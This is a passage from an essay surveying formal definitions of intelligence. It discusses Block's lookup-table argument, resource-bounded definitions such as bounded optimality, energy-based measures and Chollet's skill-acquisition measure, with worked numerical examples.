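*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) makes the measure computable more directly. It replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a chosen weight, and relates the resulting score to energy use. A tester could calculate this score, but a bundle with one program for each task would get full marks. Such a bundle scores low on the original measure because the range of environments is infinite.

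### Using a language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's new version of the C-test addresses the problem of the reference machine by using a language model. The programs are descriptions in ordinary words. A description counts as short if the model assigns its words a high probability given the start of the sequence. The test then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes while computing the continuation.

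One of his examples is a list that begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. On a minimal universal computer, this list would be extremely complex, because a program that produced it would have to contain a map of the Mediterranean. For a language model, the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a short program that produces the list.

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, using a fairly small model as the reference machine. They did worse on puzzles with higher calculated difficulty (a correlation of −0.79). Their abilities on the test had a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks. He reports that the method can certify puzzles too hard for the strongest of the twelve. These results suggest that the calculated difficulty reflects how hard the puzzles actually are,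 at least for language models.

The new test still depends on the reference machine, but it gives a reason for choosing one. It treats what people write about as simple, because the model learned from what people wrote. This makes the test less neutral between species and cultures than Legg and Hutter had hoped. The test also gives credit for memorized lists. Hernández-Orallo is happy to include lists such as the kings and queens of England, because he wants the test to cover knowledge as well as reasoning.

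### Kosoy's measure

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that depends much less on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter add up an agent's success over all environments. Kosoy instead asks how likely it is that a random program would pursue a particular goal as successfully as the agent does.

A simple form of the measure fixes a goal and a set of beliefs about the environment, then scores an agent by how unlikely a randomly drawn program is to do at least as well. Each additional bit in a program's length halves its chance of being drawn. An agent scores 10 bits if about one draw in a thousand would do at least as well, and 20 bits if only one in a million would. For a given goal and set of beliefs, changing the reference machine raises or lowers the score by at most a fixed number of bits. The 26-bit translator that reversed the ranking in the chess example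 would hardly matter to an agent with a score in the thousands.

Any behavior is perfect for some goal. For example, a blank computer gives empty replies perfectly. Kosoy therefore subtracts the length of the goal's description from the score, so that an agent gets no credit for a goal made to fit it. The blank computer scores close to zero because a program that gives empty replies is very short and a random draw of programs would often include one.

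Exhaustive search also scores poorly, even though the simple form of the measure ignores running time. One of the random programs is the search itself, so its score cannot be much higher than the length of its own program, and AIXItl's program is short. Unfortunately, this can limit people's scores too. If AIXItl could pursue a woman's goals as well as she does, given enough time, her score would be no higher than AIXItl's limit, however brilliant she was. Kosoy has also considered versions that penalize programs for the computing resources they use, so that slow programs no longer limit the woman's score. But they no longer limit AIXItl's score either, because any program that could match it with few computing resources would have to be remarkable.

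## Lookup tables and limits on a program's size

Any definition based only on outward behavior faces the same objection, because a large enough lookup table could do whatever the definition requires a machine to do within a limited time. The Legg–Hutter measure is based only on behavior, and so is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages with both.

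### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1956, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, imagined a machine with a dictionary of responses to every possible input, where the input includes everything that had happened beforehand. With the right dictionary, the machine would pass Turing's test, but few people would say that it was thinking. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that they concluded a definition of thinking has to involve how a machine arrives at its responses.

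Block turned this idea into a detailed argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they answer as one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. If the judge types sentence A, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on. A more compact version stores a tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

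The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, Martians with mental processes very different from ours could still be intelligent, as long as they were not looking up their replies.

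Block rejects the objection that any program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He argues that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a woman's intelligence is hers even though her parents helped to produce it. He adds that a lookup table created by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only look things up.

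*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine would be ignorant of recent events, because the programmers finished their list before the test. Block points out that this need not show a lack of intelligence, since someone can be intelligent without following the news, and that the programmers could choose to imitate a castaway.

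### How large the table would be

English text is fairly predictable, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. Legg and Hutter report that people can reduce the uncertainty to about 1 bit per character, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely characters. At that rate, there are about 2<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>301</sup>, likely conversations of 1,000 characters, a length well under a page, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

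The tree version has to branch only when the judge types. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, it needs about 2<sup>500</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>, branches, which is still far too many. Even if each reply took up only one bit, a table would run out of space very early in the conversation:

| Storage available | Characters the judge could type before the table ran out |
|---|---|
| A one-terabyte disk | About 43 |
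| A brain with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses of 32 bits each, as LeCun assumed | About 52 |
| One bit for every atom in the observable universe | About 266 |

Block estimated that an hour's test would require 10<sup>1500</sup> stored conversations. He assumed 100 sentences of 20 words, with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful choices for each sentence, and admitted that the last figure was arbitrary. McDermott allowed the judge messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and got about 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages. Fifty exchanges would produce more than 10<sup>18,000</sup> branches (McDermott gives 10<sup>17,500</sup>, which seems to be a slip). The table would also have to store the timing of each reply, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

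Shortcuts could make the table smaller. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks Aunt Bertha to remember it. A complete table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given, but a machine that could save the name and insert it later would need only one. Such a machine, however, would no longer just be looking up replies. McDermott argues that nobody could shrink the table enough with such tricks without solving the ordinary problems of AI research, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a change of topic. Block was more hopeful about tricks, and suggested limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or having Aunt Bertha ramble without listening. He accepted that they would only postpone the explosion in size.

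A limit on a program's size has to count the stored replies as well as the working memory. McDermott calculates that a machine could record its current position in the tree in about 6 kilobytes. The replies stored for each position take up nearly all the space.

### Whether it matters that the table cannot exist

Block replies that his argument requires only that the table be logically possible. If someone defines a square as a shape with four equal sides, a rhombus is a counterexample, even if nobody could ever draw one. Similarly, if someone defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity is a counterexample, whether or not it would fit in the universe.

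This reply is effective against a definition, but a test can be reliable without defining what it tests for. McDermott cites Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never meant to define thinking. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that did well in his test would in fact be thinking. That claim is about the actual world, where the table can't exist, so the table does not refute it.

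In *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this defense using an idea from theoretical computer science, the interactive proof, in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable challenges. For example, a woman could show that she can tell two brands of cola apart by identifying twenty unlabeled cups. By guessing, she would get all twenty right only about once in a million attempts. More cups would reduce the chance of error as far as anyone likes, though never to zero, so her success is a statistical proof rather than a logical one. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (Bradford and Wollowski, 1994) had already treated Turing's test as an interactive proof. Shieber added physical limits on how much information a contestant can hold, and argued that passing the test can then be a statistical proof of intelligence.

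The figures above show how strong such a proof could be. A table with 10<sup>80</sup> entries would cover about one in 10<sup>221</sup> of the likely continuations of a 1,000-character conversation. If the judge's choices were unpredictable, the table would have almost no chance of containing the one that occurred. If the judge always asked the same twenty questions, the conversation would prove very little, because a small table could hold the answers.

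This reasoning also applies to language models. A model that takes up a terabyte and converses sensibly for thousands of unpredictable characters of text can't be looking up whole conversations. It must be working out at least some of its replies, although it could do so in ways few people would call intelligent. Even this conclusion requires a demanding test. According to *The Turing Test* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people have claimed that ChatGPT-4 and other systems passed, but no reported test has followed the conditions Turing set.

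### Making size part of the definition

A definition can avoid the logical objection by including a size limit. For example, it could count a system as intelligent only if the system replies sensibly and stores fewer than a set number of bits. A lookup table that exceeds the limit would then fail the definition even in an imaginary universe with room for it.

Block received a similar proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who based it on Newell and Simon's view that the task of intelligence is to keep searches from growing exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the definition now depends on what happens inside the machine. He is right, but this is a problem only for someone committed to judging intelligence by behavior alone.

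Block's other reply is more serious. If an intelligent system has to avoid exponential growth, people may not qualify, since human thinking might also use methods that would become unmanageable on long enough problems. If it only has to postpone the growth for long enough, a clever variant of the lookup table might qualify, but the figures in the table above make that unlikely. Storage the size of a brain would run out after about 52 characters, while a person can converse for an hour. A million times more storage would add only about 20 characters, so the exact limit hardly matters.

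In his 2011 essay "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered whether it matters philosophically how fast a program's size grows with the length of the conversation. If the size grows with the square of the length, which is a kind of polynomial growth, doubling the length makes the program four times larger. A lookup table grows exponentially, so going from 500 bits of input to 1,000 makes it about 10<sup>150</sup> times larger. Aaronson noted that if size is what disqualifies the table from thinking, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth has metaphysical significance. Of two machines that behaved identically, one would think and the other would not, because only the first was small enough.

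Aaronson found this idea interesting but was reluctant to endorse it. He was more confident that anyone who says no program could pass the Turing test has to talk about efficiency, because the table shows that some program could pass. The idea is also hard to apply to individual machines, because growth describes a series of machines built for longer and longer conversations, while any one machine has a fixed size. It is also unclear why being small should make a machine intelligent. A more plausible view is that a small machine has to work out its replies because it can't store them all.

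According to McDermott and to Legg and Hutter, Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed that a machine should pass the Turing test and also have a compressed representation of what it knows. Compression requires finding regularities. A table of the products of all pairs of twelve-digit numbers would have about 10<sup>24</sup> entries, but anyone who understands multiplication can replace it with a few lines of instructions.

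The requirement has to apply to what the machine stores. Kolmogorov complexity would be the wrong measure, because a gigantic table can have a short description. If a short program could generate all of Aunt Bertha's replies, the table of those replies would have low Kolmogorov complexity, but a machine that used the table would still only be looking up replies.

### Who fills in the table

McDermott thinks Block and his readers paid too little attention to where the replies come from. Suppose an actor secretly types Aunt Bertha's replies during the test. This is cheating, since the judge is talking to a person. Suppose instead that 10<sup>367</sup> actors each prepare a reply to one possible message before the judge types anything, and the judge sees only the reply to the message they send. The actors could then prepare replies two messages ahead, then three, until they had recorded the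 whole tree before the test began. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors. He concludes that a table written by people is a disguised human contestant and shouldn't be allowed to enter.

McDermott then describes a way to make the table without actors. He supposes that a program could simulate Aunt Bertha's mind accurately enough to be intelligent. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that machines can run, sometimes replace a loop that repeats a step three times with three copies of the step. Because the test lasts only an hour and the number of possible messages is finite, a series of such changes could turn the simulation into a tree of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that", which is equivalent to Block's table. The machine's behavior stays the same throughout, and McDermott sees no plausible point at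 which it would stop being intelligent. He therefore argues that if the simulation was intelligent, the table is too.

An argument from small steps is weak on its own, since removing grains one by one eventually turns a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap. A more specific problem is that the compiler has to carry out a calculation before it can replace it with a stored reply, so it would have to run the simulated Aunt Bertha through every possible conversation. If running the simulation produces thought, that thought takes place before the judge arrives, and the table only records the results. McDermott insists that the compiler's changes are mindless, but by his own reasoning about the actors, the judge would be talking to the earlier simulation. Still, his argument does show that the table is a trivial case only if one ignores the work of filling it in.

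### Judging by performance alone

Legg and Hutter accept that Block's argument applies to their measure. They do not care whether an agent with a very high score uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, because either way it can solve a huge range of problems.

A table can get such a score. The total reward in each environment is finite, so nearly all of it arrives within some finite number of cycles. A table has to cover only those cycles, and a large enough one could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Legg and Hutter's position is consistent, and it suits an engineer who wants to know what a machine can do. But it also means their measure can't distinguish a machine that works out what to do from one that stores the results of somebody else's work.

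They also argue that size has no place in judgments of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we would not call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. This is a good argument against giving extra credit for smallness, but not against a generous upper limit on size, which both the rat and the person would meet.

### Small programs that a size limit lets through

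Excluding the table does not exclude every machine that Block would call unintelligent. Block imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to predict which keys she will press. It would not grow exponentially as the conversation got longer, because it would solve the same equations repeatedly. Block thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too, but that is much less clear than it is for the table. Many people who think the brain is a physical system would say that an exact simulation of it thinks.

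A size limit can fail to exclude a bundle of narrow programs, since a chess engine, a calculator and a translator fit easily on a phone. Exhaustive program search is even smaller, and Levin's version fits on a page.

Exhaustive search can meet even a requirement that knowledge be compressed. A table of the best move in every chess position would need more than 10<sup>40</sup> entries. A program of a few pages could contain the rules, which describe the game very compactly, and try every possible continuation before each move. It would play perfectly, but it could take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. A definition that excludes this program has to limit running time as well as size.

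## Definitions that limit time and memory

Some researchers include limits on time and memory in their definitions of intelligence. Such resource-bounded definitions should exclude a chess program that needs longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. It is less clear whether they exclude a blank laptop, since a laptop also has limited time and memory.

### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

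In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By "insufficient" he means that the system has a fixed amount of memory and processing power, works in real time, and is open. Working in real time means that a task can arrive at any moment and may need an answer soon. The system is open if its tasks are not limited to a list drawn up in advance.

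A receptionist at a busy clinic works under all these conditions. She can attend to only so much at once, the phone rings while she is helping a patient, and the next caller may want something nobody has ever asked her for. She cannot wait for complete information, so she answers from past experience and corrects herself later. A program that sorts names has a much easier job because it gets the whole list at the start, uses a method that always works, and takes as long as it needs. The computer's memory is finite but sufficient.

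Wang chose his definition by four criteria from Carnap. A good definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. By the first criterion, he would reject any definition of intelligence that a normal person failed to meet. He also warns that a very broad definition becomes "vacant and trivial", since most people do not consider a sorting program intelligent.

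His own definition does well by this standard. People easily satisfy the definition. A blank computer, a lookup table with fixed entries, a constant or random agent and a bundle of narrow programs all fail it because none of them adapts. Plain exhaustive program search also fails, because it starts from scratch on every problem and cannot work to a deadline.

However, a very small program may meet the definition. Legg and Hutter's table-learner records which rewards followed each action and usually repeats whatever worked best. If its table holds only a thousand rows, and it deletes the oldest row whenever the table is full, then its memory is finite. It also responds at once, accepts any task that someone can convey through observations and rewards, and adapts slightly. Wang thinks that intelligence comes in degrees, so he can say that this program has very little of it. That is reasonable,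 but it doesn't specify how much adaptation would make a system generally intelligent.

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several replies to the paper in 2020. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, found the argument thoughtful but wanted the term to cover more. He noted that the paper argues for both a definition and a related research project, a reasoning system called NARS. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, added words to the definition that suggest an intelligent system should have some discretion over the constraints it works within. This would count against the table-learner, which cannot control how it learns.

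Another reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. This would bring the definition closer to how people talk about intelligent animals and human experts. The amendment seems the most useful one for excluding trivial cases, because a system that adapts but never becomes good at anything would get little credit.

### "Limited" instead of "insufficient"

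Xu (2024) gives a more lenient definition in *What is Meant by AGI?*. He starts from two axioms, that an intelligent system can learn and that its memory and speed are limited, in theory as well as in practice. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with limited computational resources. General intelligence requires adapting to an open environment, which may change so much that past experience becomes misleading. An AGI is a computer that can do this and also satisfies "certain principles", which Xu leaves unspecified because researchers disagree about them.

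Xu chose "limited" over "insufficient" so that ordinary machine learning would count as intelligent. A neural network qualifies during training because it is learning, but he says a typical one shows no intelligence when people test it afterwards. On this view, a chatbot whose weights no longer change after release would not be intelligent from then on, unless adapting to what a user writes in a conversation is enough.

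He also considers the objection that "limited resources" is too trivial to mention, since an engineer who runs out of memory can buy more. He accepts this for special-purpose programs, but argues that a general-purpose system in an open environment may receive more data than its memory can hold, however large, and must then forget some of it sensibly. This is a good reason for designers to think about limits, but it does not help the definition exclude anything, because a blank laptop also has limited memory.

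Xu excludes exhaustive search by requiring a system to learn. He calls such search unintelligent however skilled it is at solving complex problems. But Levin's search could be modified to save each program that works and try the saved programs first next time. Xu says that a system adapts if its performance tends to improve in a fairly stable environment while its internal state changes in a certain direction. The modified search meets both conditions, although its first solution to a new problem could still take billions of years. To exclude it, the definition has to limit how long a system may take to succeed.

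### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's theory in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) starts from this question of timing. They objected that AI researchers first designed programs that would eventually reach the right decision, and only then looked for ways to speed them up. A chess program designed this way chooses the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, so it would lose a tournament game on time.

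Russell and Subramanian distinguish what is computable from what is feasible. A way of behaving is computable if some program eventually produces the right outputs. It is feasible for a particular machine if some program makes that machine produce each output at the right moment. Far fewer ways of behaving are feasible than computable. For example, perfect play in tournament chess is not feasible for any ordinary computer.

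It makes little sense to blame a machine for failing to do what no program could make it do. Russell and Subramanian propose a standard that they call bounded optimality, which asks only for the best program that the machine can run:

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L*(*M*)</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *M* is the machine, and *L*(*M*) is the set of all programs it can run. *E* is a set of environments, each with a probability. *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the expected utility of the events that follow when *M* runs program *l* in those environments. The designer decides what counts as utility. "Argmax" gives the program with the highest value.

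A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess. The computer is bounded-optimal if it runs a program with the best expected results under tournament rules. At least one such program must exist, but nobody knows which it is.

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a simpler device, a simulated mail sorter that reads handwritten addresses. The sorter has to dispatch each letter before the next one arrives, which may be at any moment. Larger neural networks read more accurately but take longer. The best program runs a quick network first and slower ones afterwards, and uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. At six letters a minute, this program did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

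The mail sorter is bounded-optimal but can only sort mail. An even simpler device can meet the same standard. For example, a chip that controls a stairwell lamp might have a single bit of program memory. The lamp stays off if the bit is 0 and on if it is 1. The stairwell is dark for 14 hours a day, and the chip earns a point for every hour the lamp is on in the dark or off in the light.

| Program | Behavior | Points per day |
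|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always off | 10 |
| 1 | Always on | 14 |

Program 1 is the best program this chip can run, so a chip running it is bounded-optimal even though it always leaves the lamp on. If an engineer added a light sensor and enough memory to use it, a new program could follow the sensor and earn 24 points. A chip still running Program 1 would then no longer be bounded-optimal, although it would behave as before.

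People almost certainly fall short of bounded optimality. Someone who sometimes forgets where she left her keys, for example, is not making the best possible use of her brain. As a definition of general intelligence, bounded optimality would therefore include the lamp and almost certainly exclude people. Russell and Subramanian suggested that AI could usefully be seen as the study of bounded optimality in complex environments and on "reasonably powerful computing devices", which a one-bit chip is not. They did not propose it as a definition of general intelligence. It makes sense as a goal for engineers because it compares a machine's program with others that the same machine could run.

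### How constant factors return

Finding the very best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if, on a machine that is *k* times faster, it would do at least as well as any rival program does on the original machine:

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

Here *l* is the program, *l*′ is any rival, and *kM* is the faster machine. *V*\* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity *n*. The inequality must hold for all *n* above some threshold, and *k* must be the same for every rival. Another version gives the program *k* times more memory instead of more speed. A program that meets the definition has a basically sound design and only needs better hardware.

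Russell and Subramanian's example shows how small *k* can be. Suppose a device has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is a best program, with an expected value of 0.25. A general-purpose schedule, not designed for this deadline, runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the one that program has on the slower machine.

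The definition sets no limit on *k*, though, so Levin's search can still qualify. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for traditional problems in which a program receives an input and must output a correct solution, asymptotic bounded optimality is equivalent to being as fast as any other program up to a constant factor. If such a program exists for a problem with checkable solutions, Levin's search is also optimal up to a constant factor, though a larger one. If the program is 100 bits long, the search might need a machine about 10<sup>30</sup> times faster to match its speed.

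Russell and Subramanian write that they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless *k* were enormous", but they don't say how large that is. Anyone who wants to use the property to exclude exhaustive search has to set a limit on *k*.

### Three identical laptops

Every physical computer has finite memory and speed, so a definition that only mentions these limits excludes no computer. Comparing machines with the same hardware makes it easier to see which requirements do exclude something. Suppose a delivery firm buys three identical laptops and wants a route of less than 200 kilometers past forty addresses. Such a route exists, and checking a proposed route takes a fraction of a second. The firm installs a good route planner on one laptop and Levin's search on another, and leaves the third blank.

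| Requirement | Route planner | Levin's search | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has limited time and memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would find a route eventually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finds a route within a minute | Yes | No | No |

The blank laptop fails as soon as the firm asks for a result, even without a deadline, but the search fails only if the firm also sets a deadline. A resource limit is therefore useful only when combined with a standard of performance.

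The choice of deadline matters fairly little, because even a much longer one lets the search cover programs only a few characters longer. Suppose the laptop performs a hundred billion steps a second, and the programs it tries need a million steps each. In one minute, it can search all programs of up to about 22 bits, or fewer than three typed characters. If the firm allows a million minutes, which is nearly two years, the search gets to about 42 bits, or five characters. A useful route planner is thousands of times longer. A definition can therefore set deadlines generous enough for slow human thinkers and still exclude the search, except on tasks so simple that a tiny program solves them.

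The comparison also shows that a deadline excludes little, since the laptop passes every row with only a narrow route planner. A lookup table would pass even faster, because finding a stored answer takes very little time, so excluding it also requires a memory limit. A bundle of narrow programs is small and fast enough to meet both limits. To exclude the bundle, the firm would have to set tasks that nobody had in mind when installing the programs, which is the openness Wang asks for.

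### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter called resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" in response to several definitions, including earlier versions of Wang's. They argued that if no machine can escape such limits, a definition does not need to mention them. But if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they had so much power. Their example of the rat with human abilities supports a related point, that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it.

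The charge that limits are superfluous is fair when a definition only says that resources are limited, as the laptops show, but not when it sets deadlines. In Legg and Hutter's own measure, the environment waits for the agent, so an agent that thinks for a billion years before each action loses nothing. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, as in the real world, the environment does not wait. If a program is still thinking when it is time to act, it may send an empty action, and the environment moves on. A measure designed this way would not need a separate resource limit, because slow agents would fail by acting too late, but a measure in which the environment waits does need one.

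The objection that limits are wrong does apply to Xu's second axiom, which a machine with unlimited memory would violate however well it performed. Xu could answer, following Newell and Simon, that such a machine would not need intelligence because it could examine every possibility. But that would be hard to defend if the machine wrote good novels and ran a hospital. A requirement to succeed within a minute avoids the problem, since a very powerful machine would finish early. The rat would have to meet the same deadline as a person, with no allowance for its smaller brain.

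Another approach is to add the missing limits to Legg and Hutter's measure. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes testing agents on games drawn at random from a language for describing games. Games that have short descriptions and need few computing resources are drawn more often, and the measure also takes into account the resources the agent uses. An agent that examines every line of play before each move should therefore do badly. So should a bundle of game programs, unless someone can guess which games will come up. The paper acknowledges that every such language is limited and biased, so choosing one raises some of the same difficulties as choosing a reference machine.

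### Checking whether a machine qualifies

Deadlines also make a definition easier to apply, because nobody can excuse every failure by asking for more time, as OpenCog's defender could. A tester can tell after one minute that a machine has missed a one-minute deadline, but if there is no deadline, even ten years of waiting won't show her that it will fail.

Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, makes this point more exact. It shows that no program can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it ever outputs 57. One might conclude that there is no general method for recognizing intelligent machines.

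Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that this does not follow. He finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, moral or safely contained, so recognizing such a trait is not necessarily impossible. Fox calls a machine intelligent if it can match any person at many or all kinds of intellectual work, and he attributes its intelligence to its program. He remarks that a machine with no program would not act at all, so his definition excludes a blank computer.

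Rice's theorem does not cover traits that include a deadline, because it concerns only which function a program computes, not how long the program takes. Two programs can compute the same function, one in a second and the other in a century, so "answers within a billion steps" is not a property of the function. A tester can easily check this trait for any single question by running the program for a billion steps and seeing whether it has answered. The program can read at most a billion symbols in that time, so only finitely many inputs need testing, and a machine could in principle check them all.

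In practice, testers could not check every input. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are about 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> inputs, and checking them one by one would be another exhaustive search that outlasts the universe. Testers have to choose a sample, preferably one nobody can predict, as in Shieber's defense of the Turing test. The deadline guarantees that each question in the sample gets a verdict.

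### Intelligence per joule

Legg and Hutter left efficiency out of their definition, although they thought a central goal of AI research was to get as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computation. Recent proposals measure efficiency. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) relates a machine's score on a list of tasks to the energy it uses, and Achille and Soatto want to measure success per unit of time or computation.

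Bennett goes further and makes energy use part of adaptability. He argues that current machine-learning methods are less adaptable than living things partly because they use so much energy, and that energy and the amount of data these methods need are now among the field's main bottlenecks. He expects larger models and more computing power to work eventually, but objects that this could take a long time. He thinks living things do better because they leave much of the control to their lower-level parts, down to individual cells. He wants engineers to do something similar by designing hardware and software together.

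Dividing a score by energy would make a poor definition of general intelligence, because a trivial machine can have a very high ratio. Suppose a person answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in an hour-long test with four options per question. Her brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 72,000 joules. A tiny chip that picks options at random gets about 25 right and might use a thousandth of a joule. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing would reduce the chip's score to zero and hers to 65, but a trivial chip could still beat her ratio. If correct answers tended to be longer, a chip that always picked the longest option might get 30 right. With the same energy use, it would score 5,000 points per joule above chance, more than five million times her ratio.

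The chip loses its advantage if the tester sets a required score before comparing energy use. Bennett's comparison of whole systems can work similarly if the task includes an energy budget, such as answering 90 questions correctly on 72,000 joules. The chip then fails, however little energy it uses. A data center that needed a million times as much energy would also fail this task, but if it answered the same questions as well and as quickly as the woman, people would say it was expensive to run, and few would call it less intelligent than her.

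## Defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A system can use information well or badly, just as it can energy. If two people who have never played chess take the same ten lessons and one ends up playing much better, most people would take that as a sign of intelligence. François Chollet, then at Google, built a definition on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and published a set of puzzles to test for intelligence in this sense. In September 2026, an AI model scored 99.9 percent on the latest version of the test, but the foundation that runs the test declined to call the model an AGI.

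### Skill and the process that produces it

When a woman plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing how to play and she must have used more general abilities to learn. The inference doesn't work for a chess program, which may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Chollet writes that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. The intelligence was in the engineers, who could have solved many other problems in the same way.

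Developers can improve a program's skill with training data as well as built-in knowledge. Chollet imagines a table that stores each situation from a video game together with a good move. In a new situation, it uses the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, this table could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling anything truly new. He thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were similar. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably.

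Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns skills across a set of tasks, which he calls its scope. To make the measure fair, he adjusts for what the system already knew (its priors), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from that experience (their generalization difficulty).

The scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that reflects how much we care about it. Chollet doesn't think any system could be general in an absolute sense. People, for example, are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore proposes to use the tasks people can learn as the scope for general AI.

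Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with. Chollet measures them against the shortest program that does the task well enough. If the system already contains half the information in that program, its priors are 0.5. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. Repeated material counts as experience only if the learner didn't absorb it the first time.

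Generalization difficulty is how far the final task goes beyond the training. Suppose a program has to label points on a line as true or false, and its training examples are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both examples, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The generalization difficulty is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is still missing, given the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if either one already contains everything the task requires.

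In simplified form, each task contributes

value × average of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

where the average is over the different courses that training might take. The system's intelligence is the mean contribution of all tasks in the scope. A course of training that doesn't bring the system up to the required skill contributes nothing.

Bennett traces this formula back to the Legg–Hutter measure because both rely on Kolmogorov complexity and treat intelligence as a property of software alone. They also share some drawbacks, since their quantities can't be calculated exactly and depend somewhat on the reference machine. Chollet admits that measuring a system's priors in full would usually be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

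### A hard-coded solver and two learners

Suppose three programs play a new card game equally well. The shortest program that can play this well is 1,000 bits long. An engineer wrote the first program by hand, and the other two learned from practice games. The value of the task and the final skill are both 1 for all three programs.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Contribution |
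|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded solver | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The solver contains all 1,000 bits from the start. Both learners start with 100 bits of relevant knowledge, such as the idea that players take turns. The quick learner gets the other 900 from practice. The slow learner misses much of the material at first and needs it again, so its experience totals 1,900 bits. The generalization difficulty of 0.4 means a program fitted as tightly as possible to the practice games would lack 400 of the bits needed later.

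The solver and the quick learner have the same total of priors and experience, because each had to get the whole solution from priors, experience or both. The solver scores zero because its engineer built in the solution, leaving it nothing to adapt to. A test of playing strength would not distinguish the three.

### Running the trivial cases

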